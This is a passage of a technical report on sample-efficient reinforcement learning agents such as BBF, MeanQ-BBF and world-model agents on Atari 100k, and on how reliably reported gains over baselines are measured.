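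Most of the improvement comes from updating the network more often, giving it more to predict, making its value estimates more accurate, and training the agent in a learned simulator. BBF uses all of these except the simulator.

### More updates per step

Each round of updates moves the value of a reward a little further back towards the decisions that earned it, so an agent that updates more often can learn the value of those decisions after less play. BBF has a replay ratio of 8 and DQN has one of 0.25, so BBF makes as many updates in one minute of play as DQN does in 32. If each update uses a batch of 32 stored moments, DQN trains on each moment about 8 times and BBF about 256 times.

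Raising the replay ratio alone soon does harm. Early in training, the replay buffer holds only a few thousand moments, nearly all from poor play. A network that trains on them hundreds of times fits them closely and then has trouble learning from the better play that follows, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. *Bigger, Better, Faster* credits this finding to Nikishin and colleagues (2022).

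Chen and colleagues looked for signs of it in the network's weights. For each layer they computed

spike ratio = largest weight / 99th-percentile weight

using the weights' absolute sizes. If 99 percent of a layer's weights are smaller than 0.1 and the largest is 2, the ratio is at least 20. They trained agents at replay ratios of 1, 2 and 4, and the spike ratio grew faster at the higher ones, particularly in the layers after the image encoder. They argue that a layer dominated by a few huge weights adapts slowly when the agent's improving play changes the data.

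The usual remedy is to reset the network at intervals and keep the replay buffer. After every 40,000 updates, BBF gives its final layers new random weights and moves the earlier, image-processing layers halfway towards random values:

new weights = 0.5 × old weights + 0.5 × random weights

The network then relearns from everything in the buffer, including the better play that became available only late in the previous network's training. SR-SPR, the agent that BBF builds on, moved the image-processing layers only 20 percent of the way toward random values. Even these milder resets let it raise its replay ratio to 16 without losing performance.

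Resets are less attractive on a live system, because a network with random final layers controls it badly until it has relearned. At eight updates per decision, BBF resets every 5,000 decisions, which would be every 17 days on a cooling plant that makes a decision every five minutes. In Li and colleagues' offline-to-online experiments, the agents that reset their networks had the largest early drops in performance. Atari 100k doesn't measure these drops because it scores agents only after training.

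A slow plant leaves time for a reset network to relearn before it takes control. BBF's 800,000 updates take about 10 hours on half of an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so the 40,000 updates between two resets take about half an hour. A plant that needs a decision every five minutes would need only six in that time, and the old network could make them while the new one relearns. A robot that acts ten times a second would make 18,000 decisions in that half hour.

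Chen and colleagues reset only the layers whose spike ratio passes a threshold, which should discard less of what the network has learned.

### Predicting what comes next

A Q-learning agent gets little to learn from when rewards are rare, but every step shows it what happened next. Self-prediction turns that into a training signal. An encoder compresses the current screen into a list of numbers, h₀, called a representation. A second network takes h₀ and the agent's action and predicts the next representation, then uses that prediction and the next action to predict the one after, and so on for five steps:

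ĥ₁ = g(h₀, a₀), ĥ₂ = g(ĥ₁, a₁), …, ĥ₅ = g(ĥ₄, a₄)

The loss adds up the differences between these predictions and the representations of the screens that actually followed:

loss = Σ ‖ĥₖ − hₖ‖², over k = 1 to 5

A target copy of the encoder computes each hₖ. If the encoder gave every screen the same representation, this loss would be zero but the representation would be useless. The separate target copy helps prevent this, as does the value loss, which requires different screens to have different values.

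This method, self-predictive representations (SPR), is part of BBF, and removing it lowered BBF's score substantially. EfficientZero, a 2021 agent that plans with a learned model, uses a nearly identical loss.

An agent can also predict the next screen itself. In *NASDAQ*, the agent's interquartile mean on Atari 100k rose from 0.23 with no extra predictions to 0.36 when it also predicted the next screen, and to 0.42 when it predicted the rewards of the next few steps as well. On control tasks with camera images, where the maximum is 1,000, the same additions raised the interquartile mean from 375 to 668 and then to 701.

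For agents that read sensors, much of the gain came from a much simpler change. Rescaling each reading by its recent average and spread, without any extra predictions, raised the interquartile mean from 645 to 834. Without rescaling, large readings dominate the learning. A cooling plant mixes temperatures, pressures and flow rates in different units, so its owner should probably try this before anything more elaborate.

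*NASDAQ* cites earlier experiments in which self-prediction did better when the screen contained distractions and next-screen prediction did better when rewards were rare. Liu and colleagues combined the two in OG-SPR, an agent for simulated control from images, and removed each part in turn. Without self-prediction, the average score over 28 tasks fell from 626 to 608, and without next-screen prediction it fell to 615.

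These losses are small. On a second scale, which divides each score by that of an older agent, DrQ-v2, removing self-prediction cut the average from 5.05 to 2.62. Much of that difference comes from tasks that DrQ-v2 can barely do. On the humanoid walking task, for example, OG-SPR scored 15 out of 1,000 and DrQ-v2 scored 2, so the ratio is large even though neither agent can make the humanoid walk.

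### Larger networks

DQN's original network has three image-processing layers. BBF's has 15 layers, each four times the usual width, and about 39 million weights. Size alone did not help. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, as the networks were widened, SR-SPR's performance peaked at one to two times the standard width and then collapsed, while BBF's kept improving up to four times and was about the same at eight.

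BBF can use the larger network because several other parts keep it from overfitting:

| Part of BBF | What it does | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Eight updates per decision | Gets more learning from each step | Score rises with the replay ratio |
| Resets every 40,000 updates | Restore the ability to learn | Clearly important, and stronger resets beat SR-SPR's mild ones |
| Self-prediction | Gives a training signal at every step | Substantial loss without it |
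| Weight decay | Shrinks all weights slightly at each update | Significant gain, larger at high replay ratios |
| Target network | Keeps the training targets steady | Critical with a large network at every replay ratio tested |
| Shrinking update horizon | Counts 10 real rewards per target after a reset, then 3 | Better than a fixed 3 or a fixed 10 |
| Rising discount factor | Goes from 0.97 to 0.997 after each reset | Better than a fixed value |
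| No noisy networks | Drops random noise that SR-SPR added to its weights for exploration | No significant change in score, much less computation |

The two schedules help the network recover after a reset. Ten-step targets, which DQfD also used, speed up learning but lead to less accurate values in the end. After each reset, BBF starts with ten steps and reduces the number to three over 10,000 updates, a quarter of the time between resets. Over the same period, the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997, which lengthens the agent's planning horizon. A reward's weight falls to about a third after 33 decisions (roughly 2 seconds of play) at 0.97, and after 333 decisions (roughly 22 seconds) at 0.997.

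Several earlier agents for Atari 100k dropped the target network because it seemed to slow learning, but with BBF's larger network, leaving it out hurt performance badly.

Researchers can also overfit by tuning an agent to the benchmark's 26 games. The team therefore repeated the ablations on 29 Atari games outside the benchmark, using two updates per decision. Every component helped on these games too, generally by more than on the original 26.

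They also trained BBF for a million steps on 55 games, again with two updates per decision. In this test, the emulator repeated the previous action a quarter of the time instead of the one the agent chose, which makes the games less predictable. BBF reached DQN's final score before 200,000 steps, and by a million steps it matched Rainbow's score after 20 million. It stayed ahead of both SR-SPR and plain SPR, which has no resets, throughout. SR-SPR started ahead of SPR, but its curve flattened and the lead had faded by a million steps. Both made two updates per decision here, so SR-SPR's early lead probably came from its resets.

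### Averages over several networks

Noisy value estimates slow learning partly because the maximum in the Q-learning target biases them upward. If all 18 actions in a state are worth 1.0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest estimate will average about 1.9.

If the agent averages five networks whose errors are independent, the standard deviation falls to 0.5/√5, or 0.22, and the largest estimate averages about 1.4. If the networks tend to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the largest estimate averages about 1.7. Averaging therefore works best when the networks make different mistakes.

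Noise also leads the agent to choose worse actions. Chen and colleagues point out that when the best two actions have nearly equal values, a small error is enough to reverse their ranking. The agent then collects weaker experience and learns more slowly, even if the errors are not biased in either direction. They tested ensembles of 2, 4, 8 and 16 networks on four Atari games. Larger ensembles generally learned faster and reached higher final scores in Alien, Amidar and Bank Heist, but the results in Breakout were uneven.

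They also found a loop that inflates values after a reward. Consecutive screens look alike, so when a reward raises the value of "left" on one screen, it also raises the value of "left" on the next. "Left" then has the maximum value on the next screen, which raises the first value further. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, replaying that moment repeatedly could push its value up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Their agent prevents this by excluding the action just taken from the maximum whenever that action earned a reward.

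In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues tested whether averaging also helps a network as large as BBF's. Their MeanQ-BBF trains five BBF networks and uses the average of their Q-values both to choose actions and to set targets. Each network has its own replay buffer, sampling priorities, and self-prediction module, so that the networks' errors stay different. They dropped the target network because the average is steady enough without it, and double Q-learning because the average already reduces overestimation.

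They compared it with ordinary BBF and with a single BBF network widened to about the same total size. All three agents made two updates per decision, with five runs per game.

| Agent | Weights | Interquartile mean | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF, widened | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.0 times BBF's |
| MeanQ-BBF | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.1 times BBF's |

The widened network did worse than the original, so the benefit comes from how MeanQ-BBF arranges its weights, not how many it has. MeanQ-BBF's lead over BBF is less secure, since it beat BBF in only 15 of the 26 games. It also takes more than five times as much computation as BBF, because computing the target for each of its five networks requires estimates from all five, which makes 25 evaluations per update instead of one.

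More updates per decision may improve BBF with less computation than MeanQ-BBF needs. At eight updates per decision, BBF's published interquartile mean is about 1.05, compared with 0.96 for MeanQ-BBF, and it takes only four times the computation of BBF at two updates. The scores come from different laboratories, so the comparison is rough. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect MeanQ-BBF to improve with more updates too, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

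### Practising in a learned simulator

A world model is a network that learns to simulate the environment. *Optimistic World Models* describes the cycle that most such agents follow:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens.
2. The world model trains on the stored experience until it can predict what follows each action.
3. The model generates imagined sequences of play under the current policy, and the policy trains on those.

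In this scheme the policy trains only in the model, and the agent uses real steps to correct that model. The agent can practise there for as long as computing time allows. It can also try actions it has never taken in a given state, which is impossible with recorded play.

According to *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), almost all current world models have a part that compresses each screen and another that keeps track of the history. Predictors then estimate the next compressed state, the reward, the next screen, and whether the game will continue.

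The model's accuracy limits the policy trained on it, and errors build up over a long imagined sequence. If the model gets each step right 98 percent of the time, an imagined sequence of 15 steps is right throughout only 74 percent of the time, and one of 50 steps only 36 percent. Much of the model's capacity may also go to the wrong details, because a loss that counts every pixel equally rewards an accurate background more than an accurate ball.

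Peng and colleagues trained Simulus, an existing world-model agent, to also predict which parts of the screen are about to change. Its interquartile mean on Atari 100k rose from 0.91 to 1.00, and its Breakout score rose from 153 to 237. When they removed the change prediction on six games, the average human-normalised score fell by about 0.4.

A model can also accurately predict the results of everything the agent does and still lead it to choose badly. Suppose a cooling plant has two settings, one worth 5 and the other worth 8, and a few unlucky early readings lead the model to value the better one at 3. The agent then always picks the setting worth 5, so the model's predictions for that setting soon become perfect, but it never gets the data that would correct its estimate of the other. *Optimistic World Models* traces this problem back to 1970s control theory.

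An extra loss can bias an agent's world model slightly towards outcomes with higher rewards, so that the agent tries neglected actions and learns how well they work. With this loss, the average human-normalised score of the world-model agent DreamerV3 on Atari 100k rose from 0.97 to 1.53. Averages of this kind depend heavily on a few games, though scores also rose in several games with rare rewards. On a live plant, the same loss would lead the agent to try settings it has rarely tried because they might turn out well.

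Some world models still do poorly when rewards are rare. In Freeway, DreamerV3 averaged 9.5 points in Peng and colleagues' tests, and two agents built on it scored 0.0, the same as random play. The human reference score is 29.6, and Simulus scored 31.2.

EfficientZero and some other agents use the model to search through possible futures before each decision. They often outscore agents that only practise in imagination, but they need more computation.

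### Where the agents stand in 2026

On Atari 100k, the best agents with and without world models are about level:

| Agent | World model | Interquartile mean | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' ensemble | No | 1.07 | Chen and colleagues |
| BBF, eight updates per decision | No | 1.05 | Chen and colleagues |
| EASimulus (Simulus with change prediction) | Yes | 1.00 | Peng and colleagues |
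| MeanQ-BBF, two updates per decision | No | 0.96 | Feigenbaum and colleagues |
| Simulus | Yes | 0.91 | Peng and colleagues |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 0.49 to 0.54 | Chen, Peng and *NASDAQ* |
| NASDAQ | No | 0.42 | *NASDAQ* |

The gaps at the top are too small to rank the agents. The order changes under the plain average, where BBF scores 2.25, EASimulus 1.82 and Chen and colleagues' ensemble 1.80. Peng and colleagues call EASimulus the first model-based agent with an interquartile mean above the human level, but they leave out agents that search ahead, and one of these, EfficientZero, had reached that level in 2021. Agents with scores near 1 can still fail to beat the human reference in many games. Chen and colleagues' agent beats it in only 14 of the 26 games, and BBF does so in 12.

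BBF chooses from a fixed list of actions, so it does not apply directly to simulated control, where an agent sets forces on a continuous scale. The next table gives average scores out of 1,000 for agents learning from camera images, after 500,000 decisions (a million frames).

| Agent | World model | 28 tasks (Liu and colleagues) | Ten harder tasks (Peng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EADream (DreamerV3 with change prediction) | Yes | | 724 |
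| OG-SPR | No | 626 | |
| MR.Q | No | 599 | |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 536 | 606 |
| DrQ-v2 | No | 510 | 486 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 485 | 559 |

Nobody has run the two leading agents on the same tasks. DreamerV3 scores higher on the ten "harder" tasks than on the 28, which include humanoids and dogs that no agent controls well within this many steps. TD-MPC2 beats DrQ-v2 on one set and loses to it on the other.

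The same agent can score very differently on the same tasks in different papers. *NASDAQ* reports an average of 463 for DreamerV3 on the 28 tasks, against 536 in the table, although the two papers agree to within a point on MR.Q. The 73-point difference for DreamerV3 is larger than OG-SPR's lead over MR.Q.

When the agents read the body's sensors instead of images, TD-MPC2 is close to the best. *NASDAQ* reports averages of 805 for its own agent, 791 for MR.Q, 783 for TD-MPC2 and 530 for DreamerV3. This version of the test more closely matches a cooling plant.

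Still, 500,000 decisions are too few to learn to control the hardest bodies. After that many, OG-SPR scored 3 out of 1,000 on the humanoid's running task, 12 on standing and 15 on walking. After two million, it scored 100, 339 and 316 respectively.

### The cost in computation

Agents that need few steps usually do a lot of computing per step. *Bigger, Better, Faster* gives hardware and training times for 100,000 steps of one Atari game, and the last column divides the time by the number of steps.

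| Agent | Hardware | Training time | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | Half an A100, one processor core | 10 hours | 0.4 seconds |
| SR-SPR, 16 updates per decision | A quarter of an A100, one core | 24 hours | 0.9 seconds |
| EfficientZero | Four graphics processors, 512 cores | 8.5 hours | 0.3 seconds |
| IRIS, a world-model agent | Half an A100 | One week | 6 seconds |

The play itself lasts less than two hours. On a cooling plant with 300 seconds between decisions, even IRIS would be idle most of the time. A robot that acts ten times a second leaves 0.1 seconds per decision, which is too little for any of these agents on the hardware listed. BBF with two updates per decision would just manage, though, at about 0.09 seconds, while MeanQ-BBF needs eight times that and would not keep up.

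Some improvements add much less training time. OG-SPR takes 18 percent longer to train than MR.Q. NASDAQ's agent reuses the output of its image encoder for several purposes, so it trained faster from images than DrQ-v2, which makes no extra predictions.

*Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, December 2025) compared agents by wall-clock time on the 26 games of Atari 100k. It found that BBF and EfficientZero V2, a later version of EfficientZero, had poor scores for the hours they took, but noted that such agents do not aim for speed. The paper's own agent completes 200 million frames within a day on a high-end desktop computer. It builds on Beyond The Rainbow, which plays 64 copies of a game at once.

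The two approaches make almost the same number of network updates. Clark and colleagues' agent makes one update for every 64 decisions, or about 780,000 in 50 million decisions, while BBF makes 800,000 in 100,000 decisions. When an emulator can supply new experience with very little computation, the agent that keeps collecting it makes more progress in a day. A single cooling plant would need 475 years to supply 50 million decisions, but less than one year to supply BBF's 100,000.

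## Are the reported gains over baseline algorithms reliable?

Reported gains over baseline algorithms are often unreliable. The team that builds a new agent usually also chooses the baseline, tunes it and decides how many times to train each agent. Some reported gains came from comparing the new agent with a baseline whose settings suited much longer training. Others may be due to luck, because the team trained each agent only a few times.

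### SimPLe against Rainbow

Kaiser and colleagues introduced Atari 100k to test SimPLe (Simulated Policy Learning), an early world-model agent. Its policy trained almost entirely on imagined play, for 15.2 million steps per game. Rainbow, the leading Q-learning agent of the time, needed at least twice as many real steps to reach SimPLe's score in more than half of the games, and more than ten times as many in Freeway.

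Kaiser and colleagues called their Rainbow baseline "highly tuned". According to an appendix, they tried different values of five settings, trained five agents with each combination, and kept the combination that did best on a single game, Pong, over a million steps. The chosen Rainbow scored 20.6 out of a possible 21 after a million steps. After 100,000 steps, the budget used to compare it with SimPLe, it scored −19.5, barely better than random play at −20.4. By contrast, the team compared seven versions of SimPLe at 100,000 steps on all 26 games.

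Later in 2019, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides questioned whether the world model was responsible for the gain in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*. An agent's replay buffer works like a perfect model of everything the agent has seen. If a world model only predicts one step ahead from stored screens, the agent should learn no more from it than from the stored steps. They predicted that Rainbow would catch up if it trained more heavily on its buffer.

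Van Hasselt and colleagues' retuned agent, data-efficient Rainbow, trained on about 3.2 million replayed moments, roughly a fifth as many as the imagined moments SimPLe trained on. Its median human-normalised score matched SimPLe's after 70,000 steps and was about 25 percent higher at 100,000. It scored higher in 17 of the 26 games by the paper's count, but in 16 according to the paper's table of scores. They had not searched thoroughly for the best settings, so Rainbow could probably have done better.

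That win was partly due to the comparison using scores from the first draft of the SimPLe paper. Kaiser and colleagues then improved SimPLe, mainly by training its world model for five times as long. Against the improved scores, each agent is ahead in 13 games.

Kielak (2020), in *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*, also found a tie with SimPLe, using a different method. His version of Rainbow makes eight updates per decision, 32 times the usual rate. It beat Kaiser and colleagues' tuned Rainbow in all 26 games, and it beat SimPLe in 13 and lost in the other 13. It trained in less than 24 hours on eight processor cores, while SimPLe needed more than three weeks. Kielak argues that imagined play cannot contain more information about a game than the real play it is based on, so SimPLe's advantage came from the extra updates.

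The ties support that argument but don't settle it, because the two agents win different games. SimPLe scored 12.8 in Pong against 1.3 for Kielak's Rainbow, but in Hero it scored 2,657 against 6,459. If extra updates explained everything, the two should have done well in the same games. The comparison casts doubt on the size of SimPLe's reported lead, but it is weak evidence about world-model agents in general, which have improved a great deal since 2019.

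### Why settings for long training fail at a short budget

Van Hasselt and colleagues list the settings they changed:

| Setting | Rainbow for 50 million steps | Rainbow for 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before the first update | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Steps between updates | 4 | 1 |
| Real rewards counted in each target | 3 | 20 |
| Steps between target-network refreshes | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000625 | 0.0001 |
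| Image-processing layers | 3 | 2 |

The original Rainbow waits 20,000 steps to collect varied experience before it starts learning, which is a tiny share of a 50-million-step run but a fifth of a 100,000-step run. In the shorter run it makes only about 20,000 updates, while the retuned version makes about 98,000.

The slow target network does even more damage. The value of a reward spreads further back only when this frozen copy of the network refreshes, which happens about 10 times in the original version and 49 times in the retuned one. The original includes three rewards in each target, so value can travel back roughly 30 decisions, or two seconds of play. The retuned version includes twenty, so value can travel back nearly 1,000 decisions. These limits are only rough because neural networks also spread values between similar screens.

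Updating more often mattered more than replaying more data. When van Hasselt and colleagues kept the original schedule of one update every four steps but replayed four times as many moments in each update, the agent did significantly worse than when it updated every step, even though it replayed the same total number of moments.

### What fair tuning requires

A baseline should be tuned at the same budget used for the comparison, with as many attempts as the new method gets. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats baselines and budgets as part of an experiment's method, so a paper should describe both. The games used for tuning should also differ from those used for testing. The BBF team came close to this by running extra tests on games outside Atari 100k.

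After tuning, the winning settings need fresh runs, because the best score among many attempts is partly good luck. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes new learning algorithms and keeps the most successful ones. In fresh runs, the winners scored slightly below their original figures on 7 of 9 tasks.

Comparisons can also leave out tuning. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compare only "fully specified" algorithms, which leave the user no settings to choose. This suits the owner of a cooling plant, who cannot try twenty configurations on it.

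The test conditions can also favour one algorithm over another. Kaiser and colleagues chose the 26 games of Atari 100k because SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play on them within 100,000 steps, so the benchmark leaves out games where neither did. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) shows that the ranking of DQN and Rainbow can change dramatically with the choice of games. It also shows that DQN's results depend heavily on whether losing a life ends a training episode. Two popular software libraries end the episode by default and two others do not, so a team can handicap a baseline without noticing.

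Some teams have scored agents by different rules. The papers on CURL and SUNRISE, two Atari 100k agents, used versions of a rule that takes the maximum of several test scores during training, whereas earlier papers used the score at the end. Published figures had put CURL ahead of data-efficient Rainbow, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored data-efficient Rainbow by CURL's rule, its results were far above CURL's.

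### How luck enters the results

SimPLe's Freeway scores show how much a reported result can depend on a few runs. In the version that van Hasselt and colleagues used for comparison, five runs had a mean of 20.3, a median of 33.5 and a standard deviation of 18.5. Those figures are consistent with three near-perfect runs and two that scored nothing. In one failed run, Kaiser and colleagues saw the chicken walk to the second lane and wait there for a car to hit it.

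With results like these, the average over a few runs depends mostly on how many of them happened to fail. *RLDISCOVER* gives an example from Mountain Car, a simple task in which a run either solves the problem, scoring about −130, or fails and scores exactly −200. Three runs of one program averaged −178.6 because two failed, while ten runs averaged −144.9, also with two failures. If the true failure rate is one in five, three runs have about a 10 percent chance of including two or more failures and a 51 percent chance of including none, which would make the program look flawless.

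Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect on Atari 100k by training five agents 100 times on each of the 26 games, a total of 13,000 runs. They then drew small sets of these runs, treated each set as a separate published study, and compared the results.

Medians varied widely from one set to the next. They were also biased, meaning that their average over many small studies differed from the median computed from all 100 runs. To see why, suppose one game always gives a score of 0.2, another always gives 0.6, and a third gives 0 or 1 with equal chance. The average scores are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.5. A study with one run per game gets a median of 0.2 or 0.6 with equal chance, which averages 0.4.

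For the self-predictive agent SPR, the typical 5-run median differed from the 100-run median by 0.03. This bias was about 36 percent of SPR's average improvement over another agent, DrQ, which was only 0.08. The size and direction of the bias depended on the agent, so it does not cancel out when agents are compared.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a median needs about 50 to 100 runs per game before its uncertainty becomes small, whereas many researchers had assumed that 20 or 30 were enough. The ranking of the two modified Rainbows is one of the results in doubt. Kielak's version has the higher published score, but the 100-run data suggest that data-efficient Rainbow may be better.

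### Intervals, profiles and the probability of improvement

Few laboratories have the computing power for 100 runs per game. BBF takes 10 hours per run on half an A100 GPU, so 100 runs on each of 26 games would take one A100 about a year and a half. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend ways to show the uncertainty in results from a small number of runs.

Suppose agents C and D each train twice on four games. C has the scores from the earlier example of averaging over games.

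| Game | C, run 1 | C, run 2 | D, run 1 | D, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The interquartile mean is 0.50 for C and 0.55 for D, a gain of 10 percent. A stratified bootstrap interval estimates how much those figures might change if the experiment were repeated. For each game, a computer draws two runs at random from the two that exist, possibly the same one twice, and then recalculates the interquartile mean. It repeats this many times, and the interval is the range that remains after discarding the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the results. The interval is 0.35 to 0.63 for C and 0.43 to 0.60 for D, so we cannot conclude from these data that D is better. Because overlapping intervals can still hide a real difference, Agarwal and colleagues advise calculating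 an interval for the difference itself.

A performance profile shows the fraction of runs that score above each level:

| Score above | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7 of 8 runs | 8 of 8 runs |
| 0.55 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 0.75 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| 2.00 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

D is better at the low end, where it had no total failure, and C is better at the high end.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of D beats a run of C on a randomly chosen game. Comparing every run of D with every run of C on the same game gives 16 pairs, of which D wins 10, or 63 percent. The measure does not depend on the size of each win, so beating a score by 0.01 counts as much as doubling it.

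With these tools, Agarwal and colleagues re-examined published results on the DeepMind Control Suite at 100,000 and 500,000 steps. Most agents did not consistently rank above the ones they had reportedly beaten. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, several claimed improvements had only a 50 to 70 percent probability of being improvements.

Bootstrap intervals can mislead when there are few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found them reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Jordan and colleagues, however, ran eight algorithms on 14 simple tasks about 334,000 times each and found that, with equal weight on every task, intervals often missed the true value unless they were based on roughly 50 to 100 runs. Part of the disagreement probably arises because Jordan and colleagues used the plain mean, which extreme runs can shift a long way. They also required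 the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once.

They estimate that reliable intervals would take 20 to 50 times as much computing as the field's best-known papers used, and they doubt that most researchers will ever pay for it. They suggest relying less on rankings and running more small, controlled experiments on why an algorithm works.

### How many runs researchers use now

Reporting of results has improved more than the number of runs. Jordan and colleagues found that highly cited papers used one, three or five runs per task. A doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), recommends at least five as a compromise with the computation required. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, uses five runs with interquartile means and bootstrap intervals, and calls this the accepted method in the field. *RLDISCOVER* (October 2026) uses three runs for many of its results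 and ten for Mountain Car. MeanQ-BBF's 14 percent lead over BBF is also based on only five runs per game.

### What an average hides from an owner

An interval describes how well researchers know the average, and it shrinks as the number of runs grows even if half of them fail. It therefore doesn't show how much one run may differ from another. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) measured this variation in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training two common algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. PPO adjusts its policy directly from its latest experience and keeps no replay buffer. A run's score was its average return over all of training, which gives credit for learning early.

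Only about a third of the results looked like a bell curve. Some had two peaks, one for runs that learned and another for runs that never did. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30 percent of PPO's runs failed, but the usual shaded band of one standard deviation around the mean did not reach the failed runs' typical scores.

Tanaka and Mahmood propose measuring the distance between a nearly worst run and a nearly best one:

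spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

They applied it to four agents on 48 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The table gives scores as percentages of the maximum, averaged over tasks. The spread is calculated from only the 21 tasks on which every agent learned something, because when all runs fail, their spread is misleadingly small.

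| Agent | Steps per run | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 20.6 | 28.9 | 35.1 | 29.3 |
| SAC | 1 million | 22.2 | 26.4 | 32.6 | 19.9 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 33.7 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 12.0 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 32.6 | 40.7 | 44.8 | 18.2 |

The world-model agents TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 had the best scores with the fewest steps, so faster learning did not reduce reliability here. TD-MPC2 had a slightly higher median, but TD-MPC had a better 5th percentile and a smaller spread. A researcher who can train 100 agents and keep the best might choose TD-MPC2, but TD-MPC is probably the safer choice for the owner of a single plant, who gets only one run.

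Even TD-MPC varies more than ordinary supervised learning, where Tanaka and Mahmood found a spread of at most 5 percent. In 17 of the 48 tasks, TD-MPC's 95th percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000. Normalising the signals inside the network narrowed PPO's spread but mostly left SAC's unchanged, so there is no general remedy yet.

### What "human-level" after two hours means

An Atari 100k agent counts as human-level when its average normalised score reaches 1. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, the human reference scores still come from the 2015 DQN paper, which attributed them to a professional player. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes the same reference player as a beginner. The median world record is about 44 on the normalised scale.

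Papers do not all use the same reference scores. Kielak also credits his to the 2015 paper, but several differ from those in van Hasselt and colleagues' table. For Boxing, Kielak's human score is 4.3 and theirs is 12.1. SimPLe's Boxing score of 7.8 is therefore 1.88 on Kielak's scale, well above human level, but 0.64 on theirs, below it.

A matching score also doesn't show that an agent understands a game as a person does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on Atari games altered by changing values in the console's memory. Most of the changes made the games easier or altered only their appearance. In Freeway, the researchers stopped all the cars. In Pong, they made the opponent's paddle stand still while the ball travelled towards the agent. Earlier work had found that Pong agents judge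 where the ball is partly from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball.

About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. They scored higher on the altered version in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was new. The agents mostly scored lower on the altered versions. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep agents, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

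The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because people could adapt during their 15 minutes on the altered game while the agents' networks were frozen. The agents had also trained for 200 million frames, so the study did not test agents after only two hours of play. Agents with less practice may have had less time to pick up such shortcuts, or they may depend on them just as much. A replaced pump or a new tenant would be the equivalent of an altered game for a frozen policy running a plant.

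### What a trustworthy comparison reports

- The budget in decisions, and the full learning curve up to that point, scored by the same rule for every agent.
- How the team tuned each algorithm, including the budget, the number of settings tried and the games used, which should not be the test games.
- The replay ratio and computing time of each agent, with at least one baseline that makes as many updates as the new method.
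- The number of runs and the score of every run, with an interval for the difference between agents.
- The share of runs that failed, and the 5th percentile or a performance profile.
- The reference scores behind any claim of human-level play or, for a real system, the existing controller's score.

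## Do the agents that learn fastest also end up best?

The agents that learn fastest sometimes also end up best, but a lead after 100,000 steps is weak evidence about the ranking after 50 million. DQfD, which started from recorded human games, led its rival for 83 million steps on average and then finished about level with it. Rankings can also reverse, and a researcher who tests at only one step count would miss this. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) argues that research on fast learning has ignored this problem for years by choosing baselines for short tests based on which agents had won long ones.

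### Seven Q-learning agents at 100,000 steps

Korkmaz trained seven agents from the DQN family on the 26 games of Atari 100k. Four of them, DQN, double Q-learning, prioritised replay and the 2016 duelling network, estimate only the expected return of each action. The duelling network does this partly by estimating the value of each state separately. The other three, C51, QRDQN and IQN, estimate the whole distribution of returns for each action. C51 assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible returns, while QRDQN and IQN learn the distribution's quantiles. Korkmaz calls all three higher-capacity models because they have more to represent.

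The table gives human-normalised scores.

| Agent | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duelling network | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double Q-learning | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| QRDQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

Early in training, the duelling network's median score is more than twice C51's and more than four times IQN's. Korkmaz also trained the duelling network, C51, QRDQN and IQN for 200 million frames (50 million steps), and the newer agents lead in those runs. The paper shows the long runs only as curves, so the size of this later lead is harder to judge than that of the early one.

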